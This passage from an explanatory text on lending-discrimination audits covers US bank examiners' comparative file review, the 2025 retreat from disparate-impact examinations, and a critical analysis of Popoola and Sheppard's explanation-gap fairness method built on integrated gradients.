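Because the researchers write both applications, they know every difference between them and don't need to search for a match or worry about overlap. Alvarez and Ruggieri still put the best-known correspondence study, by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in the same category as situation testing. Both methods change the sensitive attribute and hold everything else equal, so neither measures how race or gender has affected someone's qualifications.

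These tests can also detect discrimination that leaves no file. If a loan officer discourages women from applying, the bank has no record of them to match with anyone. According to *Comparative File Review vs Matched-Pair Testing* (2026), a guide by the compliance-software company RATA Associates that quotes the official procedures, US regulators use the phrase "matched-pair testing" for tests of this early stage. Testers pose as potential customers, and the auditor compares how the bank treats them. The company admits that software vendors, including itself, have used the same phrase for comparing real files.

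### How bank examiners compare files

Bank examiners use manuals such as the *Comptroller's Handbook, Fair Lending* (2023) to look for disparate treatment, or direct discrimination. The handbook is published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US. OCC examiners don't need to show that prejudice motivated the bank.

A *comparative file review* has four steps, which RATA Associates summarize from the interagency procedures:

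1. Select files from the protected group and from a control group.
2. Pair applicants who are similar on the factors the lender actually used, such as credit score, debt relative to income, and loan size relative to the property's value.
3. Compare the decisions, prices and terms within each pair.
4. Record whether a legitimate factor explains each difference.

The OCC's handbook directs attention to applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. A loan officer could help one such applicant fix a problem with an application and refuse another without comment. A bank does not have to offer this help, but if it does, it must treat applicants alike.

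For banks that use credit scores, the procedures include a comparison that doesn't require close matches. When a bank has refused protected applicants whose scores were high enough for approval, examiners check whether it approved anyone in the control group to whom the same reason for refusal applied and whose score was no higher than the best score among those refused. If it did, they ask the bank to explain. An approved applicant with a lower score than a refused one is stronger evidence than a close match, because the difference in scores can't explain the decision.

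When a bank makes many loans of one type, the OCC relies mainly on a statistical model of the bank's decisions, which examiners check against the loan files. If a file reveals a factor that the model omits, examiners can add it, but only if it comes from the bank's policies and the bank applies it systematically. The OCC's handbook warns examiners not to dismiss a statistical result just because a manual review found explanations for individual files.

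This kind of comparison finds unequal treatment of comparable applicants. Unlike most researchers, examiners see the whole file and can question the bank. But they pair people on the factors that the lender used, so the lender with a single income threshold of 50 would pass, because it refuses a member of group 1 who earns 45 just as it refuses Ana.

Until recently, examiners could also look for *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using this standard. In *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025), the OCC told examiners not to request or review banks' own analyses of disparate impact. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in February 2026 lists similar changes in 2025 by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the regulator of credit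 unions. The FDIC now evaluates discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment", as quoted in OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025).

File comparison remains an official method because it tests for disparate treatment. RATA Associates rechecked the documents in October 2026 and found the 2009 interagency procedures still in force. It is less clear how often examiners use them. Cooley's *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams*, a law firm's summary of reporting by Bloomberg Law, describes an internal email that deferred all of the OCC's fair lending examinations until the end of January 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises the largest banks' compliance with credit discrimination law, issued new examination procedures in July 2026. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that they largely keep the previous structure but signal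 a change in how examiners may approach reviews.

### Comparing explanations within pairs

Two applicants can get the same decision for different reasons. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) give the example of a lender that judges men mainly on credit scores and women mainly on employment history. Its approval rates for men and women could still be equal. To detect such differences in reasoning in a model, they match applicants across groups and compare explanations of the model's scores.

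For person i, the match is

$$\arg\min_j \lVert f_i - f_j \rVert \ \text{ with } y_j = y_i,\ s_j \neq s_i$$

where f contains only financial features, rescaled to have equal spread. A feature qualifies if it reflects the ability to repay, the law allows lenders to use it, and it isn't a strong proxy for S. Income usually qualifies, but a postcode doesn't. If the nearest person is farther away than a set limit, the applicant gets no match.

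This method uses CAF's other-group rule but measures distance differently. CAF compares learned representations, which can change during training, while Popoola and Sheppard compare features that an expert chose and a bank can inspect. They write that they "do not claim causal counterfactual validity" and use matches as stand-ins. In Ana's town, income would count as a financial feature, so Ana's match would again earn about 45.

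The explanations come from *integrated gradients*, a method that divides a model's score among the features. It starts from a baseline record b, moves in a straight line to the applicant's record x, and adds up how much each feature changes the model's output F along the way:

$$g_j = d_j \int_0^1 F'_j(b + t\,d)\,dt, \qquad d = x - b$$

Here F′_j is the rate at which the output changes with feature j. The baseline is the average record of people with the applicant's label and group, and Popoola and Sheppard use it for both members of a pair. Suppose an applicant earns 60 in a group that averages 50, and the match earns 62 in a group that averages 55. With separate baselines, a model that weights income equally for everyone would appear to give them 10 and 7 units of credit for income. With a common baseline of 50, it gives them 10 and 12.

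They then scale both explanations to length 1 and take half the distance between them:

$$\text{explanation gap} = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert} - \frac{\tilde{g}}{\lVert \tilde{g} \rVert} \right\rVert$$

The gap is 0 if the explanations point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. During training, Popoola and Sheppard add the squared gap to the prediction loss, along with a penalty for unequal error rates.

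They compared this with an ordinary network and five established fairness methods, none of which uses explanations:

| Average explanation gap | Six other models | Popoola and Sheppard's method |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.54–0.56 | 0.21 |
| Adult Income (US census) | 0.48–0.60 | 0.08 |
| US mortgages, 2024 | 0.36–0.40 | 0.16 or 0.26 |
| Simulated data | 0.29–0.62 | 0.28 |

For the mortgages, the figure is 0.159 in the results table but 0.26 in the discussion. On German Credit, a gap of 0.55 corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees between the explanations, and a gap of 0.21 corresponds to about 24 degrees.

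Popoola and Sheppard's method clearly reduces the gap, but it was trained to do so with the same kind of match and the same formula that they use for scoring. The other models were not trained to reduce this gap. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that their method has a structural advantage when they compare methods on several goals at once.

### What the explanation gap measures

The more serious problem is that the gap can be large even when a model applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose a lender's score is half of income, measured in thousands, and the baseline income is 42. An applicant who earns 41 gets an explanation of −0.5, and a match who earns 43 gets +0.5. After scaling, these become −1 and +1, so the explanation gap is 1, the highest possible value, even though the two incomes differ by only 2,000 a year.

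Popoola and Sheppard recognize that differences between matched people can produce a gap, but argue that the quality of the match limits the size of that gap. After the scaling step, the gap can exceed that limit for people near the baseline.

Popoola and Sheppard's simulated data suggest that this matters in practice. Only financial features determine the labels in that dataset, and S has no effect on those features, so a model can be accurate without treating the groups differently. The ordinary network ranked people almost perfectly (AUROC 0.992), but its explanation gap was still 0.29. Popoola and Sheppard put 39% of people in their "hidden bias" category, meaning that the prediction was the same but the reasoning differed. Training the network directly to reduce the gap lowered it only to 0.28.

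Differences in features that aren't matched add to the gap. German Credit has 20 features, and the seven that Popoola and Sheppard list for matching don't include savings, credit history or the state of the applicant's checking account. Two matched clients may have very different savings. If the model scores one of them higher because of savings, it may be applying the same standard to both.

A flipped record would avoid these problems, because its features are identical to the applicant's except for S. For the lender who uses half of income, the explanation gap under a flip is zero. Popoola and Sheppard reject flips because changing race but keeping the postcode can produce a person who is rarely or never observed, but they don't test matches against flips. They want to know whether the model treats the same financial facts differently because of S. A flip answers that question more directly,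 even if the flipped person is implausible, although it can't reveal discrimination through proxies.

Popoola and Sheppard also report that penalizing the explanation gap removes gaps in error rates as a side effect. On German Credit, a model trained only on prediction and the explanation gap had no difference in error rates between men and women, and an F1 score of 0.8235. A model that approves everyone gets exactly these results when 70% of applicants are good risks, so the trained model almost certainly approved everyone. Popoola and Sheppard observe that strong penalties push the model toward nearly constant predictions, but they interpret the zero gap as a sign that consistent reasoning promotes equal outcomes.

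### Differences and people outside the match

The mortgage data show how much an audit depends on what the records contain. They come from the lending records that US banks must disclose, and Popoola and Sheppard match on income, debt, loan size, loan term and property value, but not on credit score. Suppose a bank decides by credit score alone, and among people with the same income, 50% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 pass. An audit matched on income would find a gap of 30 percentage points, although the bank applies the same rule to everyone. An examiner with the complete files would see the credit scores.

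Mortgage disclosure records also contain lenders' decisions but not repayment, so "same label" there means that lenders made the same decision. The search therefore can't pair a refused applicant with a similar approved one, which is the pair a bank examiner wants to find. Popoola and Sheppard justify the rule by saying that people with the same label are equally creditworthy, but past decisions can't establish that. Their method can test a model trained on these decisions, but not the decisions themselves.

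The ordinary network's AUROC on the mortgages was 0.998, which is surprisingly high for a model that predicts lenders' decisions without credit scores. This may be because some inputs reveal the outcome, such as fields that lenders complete only for approved loans. If so, we can learn little from explanations of this model's scores about how a lender's model would judge new applicants.

Popoola and Sheppard report neither the distance limit they used nor how many applicants it excluded. The number matters because the excluded people aren't a random sample. Among members of group 0 in Ana's town, a strict limit would mostly exclude the poorest.
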